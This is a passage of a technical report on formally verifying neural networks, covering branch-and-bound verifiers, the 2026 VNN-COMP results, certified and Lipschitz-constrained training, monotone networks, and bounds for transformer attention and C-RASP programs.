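This is a small case of branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too weak to settle the question, it splits the problem and tries each part separately. Good verifiers combine splitting with linear relaxation, because either alone can be too weak or too slow. To see this, we can subtract two more units from the example:

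w = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(−2x − 1).

The graph of w on [−1, 1] looks like the letter M, with two peaks of height 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that w never exceeds 0.6. The linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 at best, whatever slopes we choose. But if we split the interval at x = 0, two of the units are always 0 in the right half, which leaves w = x − ReLU(2x − 1). A line with slope 1/2 gives ReLU(2x − 1) ≥ x − 0.5, so w ≤ 0.5. The left half is a mirror image, so the proof needs only two pieces. A verifier that used only intervals and kept halving every piece that failed would need ten pieces.

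Splitting the input range works well for a network with one input, but halving each of 3,072 input ranges once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, far too many to check. For networks with thousands of inputs, verifiers therefore often split on a unit instead, treating the case where its sum is positive separately from the case where it is negative. This condition generally cuts across the box of inputs at an angle, so the remaining region is no longer a box. α,β-CROWN handles this by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound and searching for the best multiple, which is the β in its name.

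For a ReLU network, this process always ends, at least in exact arithmetic. After splitting on every unit, the verifier is left with purely linear cases, which it can solve exactly. The method is therefore sound and, unlike Astrée, complete. Rice's theorem does not rule this out because a fixed feedforward network has no loops. In practice, there may still be too many cases to check, and the verifier stops without an answer when it reaches its time limit.

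### The ACAS Xu networks

The founding example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of instructions, and Katz and colleagues used them to demonstrate Reluplex.

Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns five scores, one for staying on course and one each for weaker and stronger turns to the left and right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

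The researchers wrote ten properties. One requires the score for staying on course to remain below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. In the contest, tools check the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 problems.

Reluplex was based on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It let some ReLU units temporarily take impossible values and then repaired those values. It split a unit into two cases only if repairs kept failing. This avoided most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Ladner and colleagues write that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

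In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The best tools usually needed a few seconds or less. On one of the hardest problems, α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, took 43. Some of this speedup comes from better hardware, since the contest provides modern GPUs.

Splitting accounts for much of the success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the same contest, searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

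The tools found a counterexample to each of the other 47 properties. A counterexample may mean that the network is at fault or that the property is stricter than safety requires, and someone who understands the system has to decide which. A proof covers only one decision by one network, so it gives little assurance about what happens as the aircraft keep moving and the networks keep giving new advice.

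### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 it compared 13 tools on 30 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. Participants voted 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total, into the regular track. The other six, with 245 problems, formed an extended track. Most teams ran their tools on a rented machine with one mid-range GPU.

The proposer of each benchmark sets the time limits. They range from 20 seconds per problem for some very small text classifiers to an average of an hour in a benchmark with only six problems, and a whole benchmark should normally take no more than six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which discourages guessing. The organizers then scale the points so that every benchmark counts equally.

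α,β-CROWN won both tracks. In the regular track it solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved all 245 problems in the extended track. The runner-up in both was vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, which solved 92% of the regular problems. PyRAT, a French tool based on abstract interpretation, came third.

The benchmark with the small text classifiers, safeNLP, raises α,β-CROWN's overall share, because it supplies nearly a third of the regular problems and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without those problems, its share falls to 91%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks in both years.

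| Benchmark | Weights per network | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 121 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 | 0 |
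| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 | 139 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 |

The difficulty of verification depends on the size of the input box as well as the size of the network. The largest network in the contest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values. When the box is very small, most ReLU units stay on one side of zero throughout it, so the verifier has little to approximate. Still, Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many weights as VGG-16.

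The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the 200 problems involving them. They contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the linear bounds on these operations are looser. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but a wrong proof was unlikely to be caught because the benchmark's proposers had already removed most images with known counterexamples. On the CIFAR-100 images, ACT solved only a quarter of the problems.

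For the traffic-sign networks, in which most weights are restricted to 1 or −1, the tools found counterexamples to some properties but proved none. Networks that take little compute to run are evidently not always easy to verify.

These percentages depend heavily on how people chose the problems. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a basic form of bound propagation could already handle, so the tools score lower than they would on a random sample. Choosing smaller boxes would raise the scores. The results are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting whether a proof will succeed on a new network.

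The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to screening text in an AI system. One of its two networks detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network classifies that list. The benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the lists for a collection of paraphrases of one sentence. The network should classify every point in that box correctly.

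For 662 of the 1,080 boxes, it does not. This is a poor result, because the networks were trained to be robust on these boxes. However, a counterexample is only a list of numbers and may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof is similarly limited, because it covers only the box and a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

### What changed since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also came first that year, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track, or 95%. The regular track changed in 2026, so the slight drop to 94% does not mean that the tool got worse. Participants moved seven benchmarks into it from the extended track, including the vision transformers and the traffic signs, and added a new benchmark of deliberately hard problems, of which α,β-CROWN solved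 38 out of 60.

On the 16 benchmarks that were in the regular track in both years, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from the CIFAR-100 images. The comparison is rough because some benchmarks used different problems in the two years, but progress among the best tools seems to have been modest. According to both reports, these tools use the same basic approach, GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound.

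Comparisons of other tools are less reliable. In 2025, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, far more than the winner. When Kaulen and colleagues also scored the contest with a tiny allowance for rounding in counterexamples, 19 of these proofs counted as wrong. In 2026, NNV solved 105 of the problems. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no equally simple test for a proof. To catch wrong proofs, they rely partly on other tools finding counterexamples and on benchmarks with known answers.

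Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came within 56 problems of α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from vibecheck. This suggests that building a specialized verifier now takes much less work, but it does not show that a beginner could do the same, because Bak had already built another verifier and helps run the contest.

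### Automating the design of abstract transformers

For each operation in a program, an analyzer needs a rule that turns a description of the possible inputs into a description of the possible outputs. Such a rule is called an abstract transformer, a term unrelated to the neural networks called transformers. The line (z + 1)/2 above is part of an abstract transformer for ReLU. Astrée's designers wrote their rules by hand, including the one for ellipsoids, and had to prove each one sound. Researchers who verify neural networks must do the same whenever designers adopt a new kind of unit.

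Language models can now do some of the work of designing abstract transformers for neural network verification. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, asked language models to propose abstract transformers and checked whether each proposal was sound. When a proposal failed, they gave the model a numerical measure of how far the proposal was from being sound, and the model tried again.

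Such a measure can help a model correct an unsound rule. Suppose the model proposes the upper line z/2 + 0.4 for ReLU on [−1, 1]. At z = 1 the line is at 0.9 but ReLU is 1, so the rule is unsound by 0.1. Raising the line by 0.1 gives the correct rule, z/2 + 0.5. A plain rejection would not have shown how close the proposal was.

Gu and colleagues report that the resulting rules were as good as handwritten ones, and that some covered complicated functions for which the literature had no rule. The language model does not have to be trustworthy, because an unsound proposal should fail the check. Users of vibecheck have less protection, because a language model wrote the verifier itself and they depend on tests and the contest to reveal any mistakes.

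This automates only part of what Astrée's designers did. They also had to notice that the programs they analyzed contained digital filters, and that an ellipse would bound the filters' values well. A trained network may have no such pattern to find, and verifiers compensate mainly by splitting the problem into smaller cases.

### How the networks compare with Astrée's programs

Small networks meet the first of Astrée's five conditions, regular code, even better than flight-control software does. They repeat the same few operations thousands of times, so a better bound for ReLU helps everywhere ReLU occurs. Small networks also form a stable family, because retraining changes a network's weights but not its operations. Engineers can run the same verifier on the retrained network, though they need a new proof.

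Small neural networks have no trusted reference program, so a failed proof may well mean that the property is false, as it was in more than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN solved. This matters less than it would have for Astrée, because a complete verifier can find counterexamples by itself.

Choosing the property to verify is a bigger problem. No language standard defines errors for a neural network, so somebody has to invent the specification. This is easiest when the inputs and outputs are quantities that engineers understand. One benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, covers networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and its properties include limits on the estimate for given sensor readings. Another covers networks that predict where a database stores an item, and the property is a limit on the prediction error. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved every problem in both benchmarks.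 For images, people mostly fall back on local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer throughout a box of inputs, even if that answer is wrong.

A bounded environment is also harder to obtain for neural networks. For Astrée, sensor limits defined a region containing every input the analyzed program should ever receive. Verification can come close to this coverage when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, so dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a verifier could check one by one. One benchmark in the contest, with two to six inputs, requires proofs over the entire range of states that a controller may encounter.

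Robustness proofs over small boxes of inputs cannot cover every possible image. Covering all 32-by-32 color images would take more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ boxes if each box allowed two brightness levels of change in each direction. Engineers can prove robustness around the images they have, but the next image from a camera will almost certainly lie outside the boxes around those images.

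## Designing and training networks to be verifiable

Airbus's coding rules kept hard-to-analyze constructs out of the flight software before anyone ran Astrée on it. Neural network developers can do something similar, because they choose the architecture and training method before there is anything to verify.

The training method alone can make a large difference to how verifiable a network is. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two networks with the same seven-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten categories. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classified correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classified correctly and for which a verifier also proved the network locally robust, here to changes of up to two brightness levels out of 255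 in every color value. Verification was tried on the first 500 test images. The network trained to be verifiable had a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 88.2% and only 1.2% for the network trained to resist attacks without regard for verification.

### Training on the worst case

Training a classifier means repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training images. With two categories, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the correct category's score minus the other category's score. If a photo of a cat gets 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the margin is 2 and the loss is about 0.13.

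Certified training calculates the loss from the worst margin in a box of inputs around the photo, as computed by bound propagation. Suppose the intervals at the output are [1.5, 4.5] for "cat" and [0, 2] for "dog". The worst margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. Adjusting the weights to reduce this loss narrows the intervals or moves them apart. Once the worst margin is positive, the calculation proves that the network is robust around that photo. To keep training stable, developers start with a box of size zero and enlarge it gradually.

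Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss, and networks trained only on them are less accurate. Adversarial training searches the box for a damaging input and trains on that, but it can underestimate the worst-case loss because the search may miss the worst input. In the cat example, the search might find an input with a margin of 1.2 and a loss of 0.26. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.26 and the interval bound of 0.97.

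The best recent methods combine the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss).

With α = 0.01, the combined loss in the example is 0.27. This is not a sound bound, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN produces the proof after training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar method. Lowering α improved clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also improved at first, then fell sharply as α decreased further.

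The AD-CERT method also uses a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already gone through adversarial training. The new network learns to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. If the teacher puts 90% on "cat" and 10% on "dog", the target margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target and keeps rewarding larger margins.

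The table compares AD-CERT with its teachers, with results in percent. MNIST contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 categories.

| Images | Allowed change in each value | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified | Teacher, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25 | 98.53 | 99.47 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85 | 93.98 | 99.43 |
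| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 73.55 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 46.78 |

α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images for any teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each. But the teachers are not unrestricted networks, since adversarial training has already cost them some accuracy. Ordinary networks have reached about 96% on CIFAR-10 since 2016. Compared with that, the full cost is around 17 points for changes of two brightness levels and 42 points for eight.

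Even these results may somewhat overstate performance. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images, every method they tried did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Their own best figures also come from settings chosen on the test images, including a certified accuracy of 30.7% on TinyImageNet, higher than AD-CERT's, with 39.8% clean accuracy.

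They also found little progress on larger input changes. At 8/255, pure interval training, a method from 2018, reached 35.4% certified accuracy and 51.0% clean accuracy after they tuned it well. Its certified accuracy was within half a percentage point of AD-CERT's.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Researchers have mostly found that linear relaxations train worse networks than intervals do, even though they give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier work.

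The first is that tighter bounds can make the loss jump. A popular rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU unit uses slope 0 if the range of its sum extends further below zero than above it, and slope 1 otherwise. With a range of [−1.01, 1], the slope is 0 and the unit's lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights shifts the range to [−1, 1.01], the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. Training changes the weights in small steps and works badly when a small step can have such a large effect. With interval bounds, the same change only moves the unit's output range from [0, 1] to [0, 1.01].

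The second explanation is that training on intervals produces networks for which intervals are fairly precise. A network can compute 0.8x directly or as x − 0.2x, and interval training favors the direct version because intervals overestimate the range of x − 0.2x. A linear relaxation gives the exact range for both, so training on it creates no such preference. Astrée's designers had to add a rule to their analyzer to handle expressions like x − 0.2x, whereas training can remove them from the network. Training too strongly for interval precision reduces accuracy, which is why a small α often works best.

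Looser bounds are not always better. Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP, a method that can shift gradually from a tighter bound to plain intervals during training. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best settings kept much of the tighter bound to the end, and certified accuracy reached 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for pure interval training. At 8/255, the best settings dropped the tighter bound almost completely, and CROWN-IBP scored about one percentage point lower than pure interval training. So the paradox seems to come mainly from optimization difficulty. De Palma mentions recent attempts to train with tight relaxations by smoothing the loss.

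### Limiting what each layer can amplify

Certified training makes proofs likely to succeed, but someone still has to run a verifier on each box of inputs. A Lipschitz-constrained network doesn't need a separate verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. Distance here usually means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate.

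Suppose the highest score exceeds the runner-up by a margin m. If the input moves by d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld. The margin shrinks fastest when this movement goes equally into lowering the top score and raising the runner-up. Each of them then changes by Ld/√2, so the margin falls by √2 × Ld. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

d < m/(√2 × L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is known and small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) gives an example with one CIFAR-10 image. A network with L = 1 has a margin of 0.34 on that image, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2 on the same image, but changing the image by a length of 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero.

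Computing the radius takes one run of the network, so a system can do it for every input it receives in use instead of relying on boxes chosen in advance. If the radius is too small, the system can decline to answer or ask a person. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

The hard part is keeping L small and knowing its value. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit, but it is often far above the true value. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two together return the original input, so the true constant is 1. With 20 such layers, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

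Designers avoid this by using orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve all distances. Each layer's constant is then exactly 1, and so is the product. Adding a training penalty for departing from orthogonality makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Designers can guarantee orthogonality by letting training adjust an unrestricted table of numbers θ and using exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns exchanged. In the two-by-two case, the result is a rotation, and training chooses the angle.

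The function applied after each layer matters too. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the previous section computes the absolute value of x, which never amplifies a change. But its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the addition can stretch them by √2 again. Scaling each layer down to a Lipschitz constant of 1 would halve the network's output. Many Lipschitz-constrained networks therefore replace ReLU with functions that preserve distances better, such as sorting pairs of numbers or taking absolute values.

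Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. Most image classifiers use convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours using the same weights everywhere. This can destroy differences, as when averaging neighbouring pixels turns fine black and white stripes grey. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances (and the image wraps around at its edges), it can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. They therefore built LipNeXt from shifts, orthogonal layers and absolute values instead of convolutions. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

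| Images | Weights | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

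The larger model's accuracy is within a few points of an ordinary network's on CIFAR-10, but it is far behind on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 26 million weights, reaches about 76% accuracy on ImageNet.

These certified accuracies are higher than AD-CERT's, but they cover a different set of changes to the image. A radius of 36/255 allows one color value to change by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 of a level each. Changing them all by two levels, as the 2/255 box allows, moves the image about three times as far. When each value is limited separately, a similar argument gives a radius of m/(2L). Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a network designed for this kind of limit, still has the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at 40.4%, with a clean accuracy of 54.8%.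 It does worse than AD-CERT on their other benchmarks.

The certificates also depend on careful arithmetic. Hu and colleagues speed up training with low-precision numbers and an approximate exponential, and restore the layers' orthogonality once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues point out that the constant's validity then depends on the arithmetic throughout training. Other designs estimate each layer's constant by a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large.

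The approach also works on networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies it to one such network, DeepLabV3, and reports limited extra training time.

### Monotone networks

A designer can also build a property into the architecture, so that it holds whatever weights training produces. One such property is monotonicity, which means that raising any input never lowers the network's output. A developer might want this for a monitor that combines several warning signals into one risk score, so that no additional warning can make a request look safer.

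The simplest way to guarantee that a network is monotonic is to allow only non-negative weights, for instance by training unrestricted numbers and using their squares as the weights. Raising an input then cannot lower any sum in the first layer, ReLU preserves the order of its inputs, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Unlike a local robustness proof, this proof covers all inputs. Monotonicity also makes it easy to find exact output bounds over any box of inputs. The output is lowest where all inputs are lowest and highest where all are highest, so running the network at those two points gives the bounds.

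However, a ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute only functions whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant instead avoids this restriction. If a network f with a single input x has Lipschitz constant L, then f(x) + Lx is monotone. When x rises by 0.3, f can fall by at most 0.3L, and the added term rises by 0.3L. Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and Mike Williams developed a version for many inputs in 2021, and the LHCb experiment at CERN adopted a network of this kind to select particle collisions in real time.

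There are no meaningful monotone results on the standard image benchmarks, because the method needs inputs known to push the output in one direction, and making a pixel brighter does not in general make a picture more like a dog. Malware detection can provide such inputs. In 2018, Inigo Incer and colleagues built a monotone detector that an attacker could not evade by adding harmless-looking features to a malicious file. It caught less malware than an unrestricted detector, which could also treat some features as signs of safety.

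### The cost in accuracy

For capable general-purpose models, the loss of accuracy looks prohibitive today. On ImageNet, LipNeXt is about 19 points less accurate than a much smaller network from 2015, in exchange for a guarantee about changes that are tiny when spread over the whole image. Certified training also loses accuracy when there are many categories. De Palma also tested the method on ImageNet reduced to 64-by-64 pixels, where it averaged 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255, while an adversarially trained teacher had 40.3% clean accuracy.

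Larger networks recover some of the loss. Hu and colleagues made each layer four times as wide, which raised clean accuracy on 400 ImageNet categories from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. More data also helps, but the amount needed grows quickly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Architecture is another obstacle. *Position* (2025) notes that until very recently, bound-based methods worked for only a few types of network.

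The usual reply is that a small monitor or controller has an easier task and may not need the lost accuracy. The MNIST results partly support this, since AD-CERT lost less than 0.6 points there. But for the larger changes, that loss doubled the error rate, from 0.57% to 1.15%. At those rates, a monitor checking a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag about 11,500 instead of 5,700. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged requests. A second, more accurate model could easily review them, but a person could not read thousands a day.

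The case for designing networks to be verifiable is stronger for controllers with a few physical inputs. Verifiers can already prove or disprove every property that the annual competition tests on the ACAS Xu networks, although those networks predate certified training. LHCb's use of a monotone network shows that a restricted design can be good enough for a demanding filtering task, at least when experts know whether increasing each input should raise or lower the output.

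There is much less evidence about monitors that read text, and some of it is discouraging. The small safeNLP classifiers from the competition failed on most of their boxes, despite robust training and a simple task. Results on handwritten digits are also a poor guide to text, because an attacker can rewrite every word of a request, which is very different from changing each pixel slightly.

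## Verifying transformers and language-model classifiers

Frontier language models are transformers, as are most of the classifiers that screen text for them. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. Some layers are ordinary feedforward networks. The others are attention layers, which update each token's vector using information from other tokens. Attention is hard to verify even in very small models.

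### How attention works

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. To update the vector at one position, a head computes a query from that vector, and a key and a value from the vector at every position it can read. To score each of those positions, it multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in that position's key, adds the products, and rescales the sum by a fixed factor.

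An operation called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It replaces each score s with eˢ and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2 and 1 become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

### Why the bounds become loose

To verify attention, a verifier has to multiply two uncertain quantities, because a change to the text can change both the query and the key, whereas in a ReLU network it only has to multiply uncertain quantities by fixed weights. Suppose one number in the query is 1 + x and the matching number in the key is 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − x², which is never more than 1. Interval arithmetic puts each factor in [0, 2] and gives an upper bound of 4.

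The same thing happens when the head multiplies weights by values. Suppose a head reads two tokens. One has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −1 and 1. The second token's weight is at most 0.73 and its value is at most 2, which gives a bound of 1.46 on the output. But the weight rises with t while the value falls, so they can't both reach their maximums at once, and the true maximum of the output is about 0.57.

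*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the difficulty in verifying attention comes from the product of query and key rather than from softmax, even though softmax makes every weight depend on every score. If the values are fixed and the scores vary independently within intervals, a verifier can find the exact worst case by sorting the values. If the query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. Once the scores can move by a moderate amount, no fast method can guarantee a bound within 0.5% of the output's range unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

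Ataei also measured how loose the bounds are on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. The test let each token's vector change by up to a set percentage of its length. For heads reading five tokens, the table gives the median overestimate as a percentage of how far such changes can actually move the head's output. CROWN is the linear bound propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on. Ataei's method tracks how the attention weights and values vary together.

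| Allowed change | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

These changes are small compared with replacing a word, which usually moves its vector by much more than 1%. The better bounds also take much longer to compute, with a median of 22 seconds per head compared with at most 0.02 seconds for CROWN. With 13 input tokens instead of five, the median rose to 382 seconds.

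The errors then grow with depth. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward network, and a verifier must treat any overestimate from one block as a real possibility in the next. Ataei examined the part of a block's response that a straight-line approximation leaves out. According to the theory, CROWN should overestimate this part by a median factor of 140, and for the smaller changes its actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted. CROWN adds up the worst cases of many separate operations, even though no single input produces them all.

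### Swapping words

Text has no good equivalent of a small change to each pixel. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

One option is to list acceptable substitutes for each word. But if each of 20 words has 10 substitutes, there are 10²⁰ variants of the sentence, and checking a billion of them per second would take nearly 3,200 years. Verifiers therefore usually work with a region that contains the vectors of all the substitutes. As with safeNLP, a proof can then fail at a point that matches no real text.

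For a single attention head, Ataei shows that the list can be handled exactly. Let sⱼ be the score of word j, and let vⱼ be its value, measured along whichever direction of the output we care about. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ e^(sⱼ) × (vⱼ − λ) > 0.

If we fix the word that supplies the query, each term in this sum depends on only one word, so we can choose the worst substitute for each word separately. Repeating this for all 10 versions of the query word takes about 2,000 evaluations for each λ, and trying a few dozen values of λ locates the worst case precisely. This stops working after the first layer, because every vector from then on depends on many words.

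### Tighter bounds for products

In May 2026, researchers in Japan published a way to tighten the bounds on products (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*). Their method starts from two natural linear upper bounds on a product. In the example above, q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x both lie in [0, 2], so qk is at most 2q and also at most 2k. Either bound alone can reach 4. An earlier method for transformers always used the first bound.

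Any mixture (1 − α) × 2q + α × 2k is also a valid bound for α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 it becomes q + k, which always equals 2 because the x terms cancel. This is still twice the true maximum but half the earlier bound. Liu and colleagues show that choosing α is equivalent to choosing the lower line for a ReLU unit, so they could reuse existing techniques, including using gradient methods to search for good slopes.

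The method was tested on ten classifiers that label film or business reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers and a normalization step simplified by leaving out a division. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model with about 14.5 million weights. In each test, one word's vector could move a distance of up to ε, and the verifier searched for the largest ε at which it could prove that the label stays the same.

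On one-layer models, the new method did about as well as the earlier one. It certified distances up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. For film reviews, its search averaged 6 seconds with one layer and 974 seconds with six, while the earlier method averaged 11 seconds with six.

It is hard to tell whether the certified distances are large enough to be useful. Liu and colleagues compare them with the earlier method's distances but do not report what share of sentences they could verify at a fixed distance. They acknowledge that the region around a word may contain few meaningful alternatives. In a smaller test at a fixed distance, the guaranteed margin on a three-layer model improved by only 0.5%, or by 1.6% when combined with a better softmax bound.

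These models are much smaller than frontier models. Kimi K3, for example, has about 190,000 times as many weights as TinyBERT. An attacker also would not limit themselves to one word. Practical proofs about a model like Kimi K3 would require some other restriction as well as better bounds on products.

### Transformer programs

One such restriction is to replace the trained network with a program in a language that expresses the kinds of calculation transformers can do. C-RASP is a language of this kind, in which programs read a string from left to right, count things and compare the counts. A program that recognizes correctly nested brackets looks roughly like this:

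```
opens  = number of "[" so far
closes = number of "]" so far
bad    = closes > opens
accept = (bad has never been true) and (opens = closes)
```

The string "[]][" has two brackets of each type, but the program rejects it because closes exceeds opens at the third character.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. The verifier translates a C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and passes it to an existing model checker. The checker can prove, for instance, that two programs accept the same strings, or that one accepts every string the other accepts. These proofs cover strings of every length, unlike the robustness proofs above. No algorithm can settle all such questions, because even whether a C-RASP program accepts a trivial set of strings is undecidable.

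The researchers also wrote a tool that finds a C-RASP program from examples of strings to accept and reject. It makes random changes to a candidate program and tends to keep the ones that help. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark, while training a transformer such as GPT-2 on some of the same tasks could take hours.

However, the proofs apply to the new program and not to any trained transformer. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealized models, so developers would have to deploy the program itself. C-RASP can check whether a string contains more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even. For tasks as simple as matching brackets, developers would normally write ordinary code. The approach would be more useful if it could learn rules that people find hard to write down, but the bracket-style benchmarks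 do not test whether it can.

### Approximating a transformer by an automaton

A weighted automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each move between states has a weight, and the machine combines these weights into a number for the whole string, such as its probability. Researchers have algorithms for comparing and analyzing these machines, so if a small automaton closely matched a transformer, one could analyze the automaton instead.

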